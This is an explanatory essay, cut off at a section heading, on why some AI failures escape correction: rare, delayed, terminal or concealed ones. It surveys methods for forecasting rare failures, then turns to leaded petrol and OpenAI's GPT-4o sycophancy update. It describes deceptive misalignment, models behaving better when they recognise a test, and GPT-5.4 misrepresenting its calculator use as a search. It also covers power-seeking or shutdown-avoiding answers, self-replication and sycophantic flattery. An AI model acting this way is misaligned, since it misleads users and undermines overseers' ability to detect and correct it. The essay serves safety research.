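# Why some AI failures give no corrective feedback, and which of the reasons lead to catastrophe

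## How failures are corrected, and the argument that fatal ones are not

Engineers have made most technologies safe by letting them fail and then fixing the cause. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) handle many everyday faults this way. When a chatbot gives a bad answer and users complain, for example, the developer trains the model again. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, also worry about failures that this method might miss. Some of them expect that a very capable system with the wrong aims could disempower or kill humanity, and nobody could learn from that and try again. Their concern centres on *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend.

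In a *correction loop*, a failure happens, someone notices it, someone understands it, and someone fixes it before it can cause worse harm. The loop depends on *corrective feedback*, meaning information from a failure that reaches people who can still act on it.

In July 2021, a software fault went through all four steps in a few days. Google released an update to Chrome OS, the operating system of its Chromebook laptops, and people who installed it could no longer log in. Afifi-Sabet reported in *Google coding typo effectively bricks Chrome OS devices* that the cause was a typing error in the code that guards users' encryption keys. A condition had one ampersand where C++ needs two, so the machine rejected correct passwords. Users noticed almost at once and wrote hundreds of posts about it on Reddit. Google's engineers found the bug, halted the rollout on a Tuesday and released a repaired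 version the next day.

Some users still lost their files. Google's stopgap advice was to reset the laptop, return it to an older version, or remove the account and add it again, and Moore's *Chrome OS download locked users out of their devices* reports that all three wiped the files stored on the machine. *Google just pushed out a new Chrome OS 91 build* (Android Police, 2021) notes that users who had already reset their laptops when the fix came out never got their files back. The update had also skipped several of the test channels where a small group of users would normally meet such a fault first. A working feedback loop therefore keeps harm from spreading but does not prevent the first harm, and people accept this because the early losses are small compared with what the repair saves.

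### Wentworth's argument

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth bases an argument about human extinction on this loop, which he calls the iterative design loop. A "world" here is one way the future might go. In worlds where trial and error can handle alignment, he writes, "we probably survive", because people who can see the problems can probably fix them, or at least avoid making them worse. So the worlds in which AI kills us are mostly worlds in which the loop fails. Wentworth concludes that anyone who wants to lower the risk of extinction should work mainly on those worlds.

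The inference uses conditional probability, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the loop works in 90 percent of futures, and 1 percent of those end in extinction. In the other 10 percent the loop fails, and 30 percent of those end in extinction. The total risk of extinction is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 3.9 percent, and about three quarters of it comes from the 10 percent of futures where the loop fails.

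The argument is fairly modest in this form. It requires survival to be much more likely where the loop works, but it doesn't establish how common the futures where it fails are. It also doesn't imply that a failed loop is usually fatal. In the invented example, seven in ten futures with a failed loop turn out fine. Wentworth is far more pessimistic about iteration than the argument requires. Max Harms disputes Wentworth's confidence in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), but agrees that iteration on a very powerful system would probably fail.

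Wentworth begins with two reasons the loop might fail that he expects his readers to know. One is *fast takeoff*, a sudden jump in capability, after which the design of the first system to make the jump has to be right on the first try. The other is *deceptive inner misalignment*, in which a system has aims of its own and behaves well to deceive its overseers, so they learn nothing from watching it. He considers these among the most obviously dangerous reasons but not the most robust, and he spends most of his essay on three duller ones.

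The first of the three is that people hide problems, often without meaning to. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers for reducing the error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop writing code that reports errors, the software fails silently, and the dashboard improves while the customers' experience slowly gets worse. He thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, has the same effect. People rate what the model does, and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. This fixes some problems but also favours bad behaviour that the raters overlook, even in a weak model incapable of deceit. Wentworth argues from the analogy and the logic of selection, and does not measure how much RLHF hides compared with how much it fixes.

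He does answer the objection that organisations reward their staff for hiding problems all the time, and humanity is still here. He replies that wiping out the species was hard with the capabilities humans had in the twentieth century. This reply depends heavily on the size of the possible damage, which is separate from whether anyone sees the problem.

Failures can also go uncorrected because people don't know what to look for. In Wentworth's example, someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage, receives a design that works, and publishes it. This person never thought to ask whether the design could easily be converted into a bomb, and testing whether the generator worked would not have prompted the question. Asking the AI the right questions helps only if the person can check its answers. A medieval lord who watches a stranger make gunpowder has no easy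 way to tell a true warning about an explosion from a false one. Hiring an expert leaves a similar problem, since people outside a field are bad at telling its good practitioners from its bad ones. Wentworth also includes leaded petrol as an example, because only decades of large-scale use could have revealed its damage.

Wentworth takes his last reason, *getting what we measure*, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep what works. This method fails if the goal is to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because Bob may say he is satisfied whether he has been helped or merely persuaded. Trial and error needs a measure of success, and Wentworth holds that such a measure is a large part of what alignment lacks.

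### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

How much a broken feedback loop matters depends on how much damage one error can do before anyone repairs it. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation *low-stakes* if no handful of decisions matters much, so that only the system's average behaviour counts, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. This rules out, for instance, AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources from humans.

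Where the condition holds, developers do not have to foresee every tricky case. When the world changes, the system does badly for a while, then adapts once they retrain it on the new data. Because each mistake does little harm, so does the process of adapting.

Christiano also gives a formal version. A system makes T decisions in a row. Write U_t(y) for the expected value of the future if the system chooses y at step t and behaves perfectly ever after. Let ρ be the largest difference that any single choice can make to this value, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can train on a result. The goal is a total outcome that falls short of a perfectly aligned system's by no more than about

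ρ × k × √T.

The reasoning starts by splitting the total shortfall into the shortfalls of single decisions. Let y_t be what the system actually chose at step t and y\*_t what an aligned system would have chosen. Choosing y_t and then behaving perfectly is the same course of events as behaving perfectly from step t+1 onwards, so U_t(y_t) equals U_{t+1}(y\*_{t+1}). The intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

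U_1(y\*_1) − U_T(y_T) = the sum over all t of [U_t(y\*_t) − U_t(y_t)].

No term in that sum exceeds ρ, and training on each result should make the terms shrink. For convex problems, which are mathematically convenient, theorems bound the sum to the order of √T. Christiano grants that training neural networks is not a convex problem, but he expects a similar bound on heuristic grounds. He also assumes here that developers can score each decision correctly, which is the part of alignment that his low-stakes setting deliberately leaves unsolved.

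With ρ at 1 unit, k at 100 and a million decisions, the formula allows a loss of about 100,000 units in total, or a tenth of a unit per decision. At a hundred million decisions, it allows only a hundredth of a unit per decision, so early errors have little effect on the average. But if a single decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as that entire value, and the formula allows all of it to be lost.

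In the *high-stakes* setting, a single action could be catastrophic. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, say developers should aim to avoid the worst case in this setting, and aim for good average performance where no single action is catastrophic. To avoid the worst case, they propose generating examples that make the model fail and then training on them, which deliberately corrects failures where they are harmless.

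According to Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, nearly all of learning theory assumes the low-stakes case, in which a learner can recover from any error. An algorithm can then try everything and make up the losses later, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They give the example of a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner cannot tell which is which without trying one, and its choice is permanent. They propose letting the learner ask a mentor before it acts in unfamiliar situations. They prove that such a learner can come to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, provided that knowledge carries over between similar situations. The mentor need not be perfect,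 but the proof compares the learner only with the mentor, so it does not guarantee that the learner will avoid a new danger that the mentor would blunder into.

Developers can sometimes turn a high-stakes setting into a low-stakes one by limiting what the system can reach. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI system doing its internal research is safe. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They also keep retraining the system during use. Buhl and colleagues claim that a small rate of error is tolerable under these limits. They say the argument fails in a high-stakes context, where a few errors can do great harm before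 any retraining, and they do not think anyone can yet make a strong version of it, even for the contained system.

"Low-stakes" errors can still do harm. Christiano points out that things could get worse through many small steps, each too minor to matter by itself and none of which humans understand. Retraining fixes such errors only if somebody can recognise them as errors.

### Five causes of missing feedback

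Five causes account for most of the ways in which an AI failure can escape the correction loop.

- *Rarity*: the failure happens so seldom that a test of practical size will probably contain no instance of it.
- *Delay*: the harm appears only long after the action that caused it.
- *A capability threshold not yet reached*: no existing system has the level of ability without which the failure cannot happen at all.
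- *Terminal outcome*: the failure destroys the learner or the means of correction, so that no further attempt follows.
- *Concealment*: the failure, or the disposition to it, is present, but the system's behaviour or the training that shaped it keeps observers from seeing it.

Correction cannot begin until testers see a failure, and they may not see one because it is rare or because systems have not yet reached the threshold at which it occurs. More testing will eventually turn up a rare failure, but no amount of testing will make today's systems produce a failure they are not capable of. There may also be a way to assess rare failures without observing them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores how to estimate the probability of a catastrophic behaviour without first finding an input that triggers it.

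Delayed harm keeps people from noticing a failure early, and often from repairing it as well, because the product may be everywhere by the time anyone connects the harm with its cause. A terminal outcome prevents only repair, since people might notice the failure and understand it perfectly but have no means left to act. An attempt that could end this way is a *critical try*, and the dispute over a "first critical try" with powerful AI is about whether humanity will face one.

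Concealment breaks the loop at the noticing step, and it takes two forms. In *active concealment*, a system behaves well because it is, or may be, observed, but it is disposed to behave otherwise. Wentworth's deceptive inner misalignment is an example. In *passive hiding*, nobody intends to deceive, but training or incentives have removed the problems people could see and left the others, as with the executive's dashboard.

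Wentworth's gunpowder and Bob and Alice examples, unlike any of the five, break the feedback loop at understanding. Everything happens in plain view, but the observer cannot tell that it is a failure. Buhl and colleagues designed their whole scheme around this difficulty, since humans may be unable to judge whether a more capable system's work is good.

The causes also combine. A rare failure that is not terminal will sooner or later show itself and get repaired. If it is terminal as well, its first appearance may be its last. Four questions help to tell such cases apart:

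1. Does the failure send any signal at all?
2. Does someone able to act survive to receive it?
3. Can people obtain the signal earlier, for instance from a simulation or a weaker system? Here much depends on *transfer*, which is how far lessons from safe conditions still hold in dangerous ones.
4. Does the remedy still work if the system resists it? Google's patch met no opposition from the laptops it repaired, but an AI system with aims of its own might act to defeat its retraining.

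## Rare failures: forecasting what small tests miss

A model that passes 3,000 safety tests without a failure may still fail once in every 1,000 uses. Suppose it fails on each query with a fixed probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If p is 3/n, this chance is about e^(−3), or 5 percent. So n clean tests rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, but they don't rule out lower ones.

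A failure that happens once in a million queries has about a 0.3 percent chance of turning up in 3,000 tests. If people then send the released model a billion queries, the failure will happen about 1,000 times. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once before release, the developer would need three million tests.

According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models handle billions a day. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn about a rare failure from fewer queries than it would take to see one.

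### Forecasting from near misses

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 99 times may comply on the hundredth. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measure each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single response to it shows a given behaviour. Two queries that both drew a safe answer may have elicitation probabilities of one in fifty and one in a billion, and an ordinary pass-or-fail test would not reveal the difference.

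Much of the danger after release comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A large population of users will also send some queries that are worse than any in the test set. Among 1,000 queries, one expects about one from the worst thousandth of all possible queries. Among 100,000, one expects about one from the worst hundred-thousandth. Jones and colleagues estimate how bad that one will be, in four steps:

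1. They measure the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. They turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score.
3. They take the ten highest scores. For each, they note the fraction of test queries that score at least as high, which in a set of 1,000 is 1/1,000 for the top score and 10/1,000 for the tenth. They then fit a straight line, log(fraction) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
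4. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the fraction to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = (−log n − b)/a. They convert this back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The third step assumes that the points lie on a line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the largest values from many distributions approach one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the fraction falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues support this pattern mostly with experiments. Their only other reason to expect it here is a loose analogy with the way a model's errors shrink as its training grows.

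Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests 1,000 queries and sees no failure. The worst query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the tenth worst has 1 in a million. Their scores are −2.22 and −2.63, and the logarithms of their fractions are −6.91 and −4.61. The line through these two points, which also passes through the eight in between, has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For the worst of 100,000 queries, the logarithm of the fraction is log(1/100,000) = −11.51, so the forecast score is (−11.51 + 19.52)/(−5.68) = −1.41, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of about 0.017.

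The worst query among 100,000 should produce the behaviour about one time in sixty. If the developer had drawn only one answer to each test query, the ten worst test queries would have had about one chance in 6,000 of producing it even once. But a user who found the worst of the 100,000 after release and sent it 100 times would have about a four in five chance of getting the behaviour at least once.

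To check the method, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests to write 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling.

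The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, which Jones and colleagues consider the more dangerous mistake because it gives developers a false sense of security. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If this average and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by more than a thousandfold on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors were small in absolute terms, averaging less than 0.02. Still, a developer cannot tell from a single forecast of this kind whether a failure will happen once or a thousand times.

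Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to real misuse. They drew at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key part of the instructions. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The researchers also applied the method to misaligned actions. The model answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model for its product. The bad answers would increase the model's power or keep it from going offline. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no test prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one, which are the questions where a developer would most need a forecast.

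The experiments were much smaller than a real product's deployment. The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues studied had about a thousand times as many queries as the test set, few enough to test them all. The researchers had to stay at this scale because they needed the true answer to compare with their forecasts. They expect the same line to hold for billions of queries, but their results do not show that it does.

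### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has gathered much larger samples by reusing its customers' past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this *deployment simulation* in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same grader checks real conversations, so OpenAI can compare its forecast with what happened.

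Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released the model that month. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing their method with, and both corrections made the method look worse.

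OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of 1.5-fold over several models, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The biggest errors were roughly ten times as large. For GPT-5.4, the worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to technical mismatches between the simulation and the live product. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without these mismatches.

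A developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Deployment simulation did not beat this assumption overall for GPT-5.4. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8. However, nobody knows beforehand which categories those will be, so a developer cannot trust the method only there.

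The method was better at forecasting whether a problem would grow or shrink. Over three releases, 13 of the rates for prohibited content changed by at least that factor. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so for 7.

Because the method counts failures, it is subject to the 3/n rule. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure is rarer than that would take about 600,000 replies without one. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of containing it.

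The limit is less favourable for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real replies for new problems and found none. They assumed that the search would catch any new problem that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such problems. This put their detection threshold at about 0.003 percent, or 1 in 35,000. A problem at that rate would appear 20 times in the sample on average, with about a half-percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The search could still have missed a problem that occurs once in 100,000 replies, which would mean 10,000 cases in a billion.

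Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. This recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, can spoil a test because the model may behave better than it otherwise would. Williams and colleagues compared real ChatGPT conversations, simulated ones and a collection of ready-made evaluations, all with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each transcript came from an evaluation. Other monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. One looked for remarks that the conversation was an alignment test, and another looked for any reasoning about oversight.

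| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Ready-made evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment evaluations only) |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The judging model relied mostly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions. When it misjudged real conversations, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

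The comparison has two limits. First, GPT-5.2 was replying to users' conversations with GPT-5.2, so the comparison leaves out any clues a new model might find in a conversation with an older one. Second, two of the three measures depend on the model writing down what it has noticed, and Williams and colleagues accept that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent.

Replay is harder when a model acts as well as chats. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, change them or reach the internet. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm testers are trying to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. The simulating model had aids such as the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and read-only access to some network services. GPT-5.4 then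 had to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent of the time with them, which is close to chance.

### Making a failure common and correcting for it

Counting becomes impractical for failures much rarer than one in a million. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, by the physicists Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), describes a way round this called *importance sampling*. Researchers draw samples from a distorted version of the model in which the rare event is common. To correct for the distortion, they weight each sample by the probability of its text under the real model divided by its probability under the distorted one.

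Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million under the real model and one in ten under the distorted model. Its weight is the ratio of these probabilities, 1/100,000. A thousand samples from the distorted model contain about 100 harmful answers. Multiplying 100 by the weight and dividing by 1,000 gives one in a million, the correct rate. Direct testing would have needed millions of samples to find this rate.

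Dorman and colleagues demonstrate their version by estimating how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the idea to harmful answers. They make an unsafe version of a model by activation steering, which shifts the model's internal signals in a chosen direction while it runs. They then reweight the unsafe model's answers to estimate how likely the original model is to answer a particular query harmfully, which takes fewer samples than testing the original directly.

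A bad estimator can also return zero, which a developer might mistake for safety. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies the chance that a random input makes a small model produce one particular word or word fragment, where the true chance is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often finds no such input, and so estimates zero. Parulekar and Liu propose a method that works on the model's internal activations and approaches the event in stages. It is less biased than the best earlier method on two of their three models, and nearly ties with it on the third. But if underestimates count as much worse than overestimates, the earlier method can score better, because it tends to guess too high. A developer might reasonably prefer an estimator that errs toward overestimating the chance of a catastrophic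 failure.

Working in stages also helps researchers who can't see inside a model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) find the prompts that draw the worst replies, generate similar prompts, keep the worst of those, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach behaviour that only one prompt in 10,000 would produce. They estimate how often models write far too much or get stuck repeating themselves, in some cases from as few as 200 replies. Their prompts come from a random generator, not users, and they warn that the results compare models under fixed conditions and do not estimate rates in real use.

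Before most of this work on forecasting, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tested the adversarial training they had proposed. They wanted to keep a story-writing model from describing injuries, so contractors searched for descriptions of injuries that a filter would miss. After the filter was trained on these examples, contractors could still find new failures, but it took them about twice as long, 26 minutes instead of 13 with a software tool and 44 instead of 20 without it.

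This kind of search does not measure how often a failure will happen. Jones and colleagues note that it can find failures too rare to occur in use, and can miss others because the searchers looked in the wrong place. But unlike a forecast, which produces only a number, it gives developers actual examples to train on.

### What the forecasts take for granted

The calculations above assume that queries after release resemble the queries in the test. Jones and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and do not test what happens when it is false. Users may find new uses for a more capable model, and attackers adapt. Someone who discovers a query that causes a failure will send it again and may pass it on, so a failure that was one in a million among random queries can become common within a day. Williams and colleagues draw their queries from real use and still caution that their results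 do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do.

A developer can reduce this problem by continuing to forecast after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability as real queries come in and using the fitted line to judge how much longer the deployment can run at low risk. These estimates would draw on current queries and improve as the deployment grew.

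The methods also work only if the failure has a probability above zero in testing. If p is zero, the score −log(−log p) is minus infinity, and a line cannot be extrapolated from it. Importance sampling also fails if the distorted model never produces the event. A failure that requires an ability no current model has will have zero probability until a capable model exists. A model that behaves differently when tested may have a near-zero probability of failure in the test and a high one outside it.

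### When a rare failure is dangerous

Developers can learn about a rare failure from deployment even if every forecast missed it. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure will happen about 1,000 times a day, with the first case coming after about a minute and a half on average. If the company keeps records and checks them, and no single case does great harm, it will soon have corrective feedback from more examples than any test would have given it.

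Calculator hacking is a modest example. It appeared with GPT-5.1, when OpenAI was not tracking it. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search of a simulated deployment would have caught it before release, though they already knew about the problem when they ran the test. OpenAI then began to measure the problem, but the repair did not last. In real use, the rate roughly tripled, from 11 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 35 for GPT-5.4.

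A terminal failure leaves no second case to learn from. If a model will handle a billion queries and a single failure would be terminal, its failure rate must be below about one in 100 billion to have a 99 percent chance of getting through all of them. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need 300 billion clean tests to establish this, which is 300 times the number of queries in the deployment. A forecast from 1,000 test queries would have to extrapolate across eight powers of ten, and Jones and colleagues checked theirs across three at most. Containment, such as the sealed data centre of Buhl and colleagues, would be safer.

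Failures that nobody sees are also dangerous, whether they are rare or common. The study of ChatGPT traffic left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and anything sent through OpenAI's API. OpenAI may monitor these in other ways, but the forecasts do not cover them. Even with the full conversation, a grader can miss a failure if the reply looks fine and the harm comes later.

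Gerrit Großmann, a computer scientist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough, partly because even a tiny failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses. This is correct, and the size of the harm depends on how fast the developer responds. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure that goes unrepaired for a week happens 7,000 times. People can live with 7,000 wrong answers, but if each failure gives someone working instructions for a weapon, a week is far too long to wait for a fix, even though the developer survives to make it.

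Großmann gives two further and stronger reasons to doubt that a small failure rate is safe. First, a single failure can multiply. If an AI system copies itself to other machines after it goes wrong, the number of harmful events no longer depends on the failure rate, and the harm may grow faster than people can repair it. Second, competition may favour systems whose behaviour drifts away from what people intended, so a rate measured today may not hold next year. He cites experiments on both replication and drift but does not estimate how likely either is to get out of control. But if a failure can spread by replication, its first occurrence may be terminal, and the calculation for a billion queries applies to it too.

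## Delayed harm: leaded petrol and the GPT-4o sycophancy update

A product can do harm every time it is used and still go uncorrected if the harm takes years to appear. Wentworth's example in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* is leaded petrol, which motorists burned for almost a century. Scientists warned of the danger before the fuel went on sale, though his claim that no laboratory test could have revealed the damage is true of some of it.

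### Leaded petrol, 1922 to 2021

In 1922, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engine "knock", a fault that limited the power of cars. That October, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that the additive was a serious threat to public health. He reported that making it had already caused several severe cases of lead poisoning, and he expected lead dust to linger near the ground on busy streets. One senior official wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985).

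Sales of leaded petrol began on 1 February 1923. The first public disaster came in October 1924, when, over five days, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other symptoms of lead poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel. The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines announced that exhaust fumes posed no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the bureau's research, and the contract let the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, veto anything the bureau wanted to publish.

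Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, the month the US Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted there that lead poisoning would spread so gradually that the fuel would be in nearly universal use "before the public and the government awaken to the situation". Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, argued that any poisonings should have come to light in 27 months of sales. That would have been a fair argument about a poison that acts within weeks, but not about one that acts as gradually as Henderson predicted.

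The conference asked for a committee of scientists, which examined 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers. In *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, Howell, Chesney and colleagues (1926) reported "no good grounds" for a ban at present. But they had found that some of the men were storing small amounts of lead in their bodies, and they warned that longer experience might show that the stored lead led to chronic disease. They urged Congress to pay for further study under the Surgeon General. Rosner and Markowitz found that this never happened. Ethyl and scientists it paid did the later research instead.

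By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009). In it, Bridbord and Hanson describe drafting the first federal health rule against leaded petrol at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA issued the rule in December 1973, and an appeals court upheld it in 1976. Between the late 1970s and about 2000, the share of young children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98 percent, mostly because of the change in petrol. Other countries took longer. According to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a United Nations Environment Programme press release, 117 countries still used the fuel in 2002. Algeria, the last of them, stopped in July 2021.

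*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that people living in the United States in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, an average of 2.6 points each. Those born between 1966 and 1970 had lost an average of 5.9 points. The estimate covers lead from all sources, of which petrol was the largest. No national blood surveys exist from before 1976, so for earlier years McFarland and colleagues inferred children's lead levels from the amount of leaded petrol that Americans used.

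### The early warning and the late proof

Wentworth is right about the loss of intelligence. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, there was no convincing evidence until 1979 that fairly low levels of lead reduce IQ. In that year, 56 years after leaded petrol first went on sale, Needleman and colleagues showed that among children with no symptoms of poisoning, those with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests.

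Leaded petrol was used so widely that it had also removed the comparison group researchers needed to measure its harm. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites a survey from 1976 to 1980 in which 99.8 percent of young American children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Bridbord and Hanson point out that nobody could have identified the effects of the lowest levels until the phase-out had produced children with less lead in their blood.

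But early laboratory work showed that lead was getting where it should not be. The proceedings of the 1925 conference record that Henderson pointed to two results other speakers had presented that morning. The Bureau of Mines had run exhaust gases through a chamber for some months, and the dust in it was 10 percent lead. In another laboratory, control animals that were supposed to receive no lead had absorbed some from their surroundings. Together with what doctors already knew about lead, these results were a reason to investigate whether street dust would harm children, though neither proved that it would.

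The early signal therefore reached people in time, but the later steps of the feedback loop failed. Companies with a stake in the answer controlled most of the research. Most health officials at the conference wanted proof of injury before they would support a ban. Henderson told the conference that the Surgeon General had no power to forbid the fuel, or even to spend public money investigating it, without an act of Congress. Congress later gave the EPA that kind of power, and the agency acted in 1973, six years before Needleman's study, so the correction did not depend on that proof.

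### GPT-4o and the wrong short-term signals

OpenAI took four days to start withdrawing a harmful update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model fuelled users' anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

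The update added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The tests before release missed the problem for different reasons. The new version did well on fixed sets of questions, but none of the sets used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. The small group liked the new version, but the reactions OpenAI measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down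 ratings, so the test probably shared the bias of the reward it was supposed to check.

The only useful warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users' reactions were positive. Over the weekend after the release, the company saw the problem in early use and users' comments. The public noticed too. Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that several journalists had already contacted him about it.

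OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release on testers' judgement even when the metrics look good. Both changes address what went wrong in April. The correction was also fast partly because of luck, since the flattery was crude enough for users to notice within days.

### What users' ratings leave out

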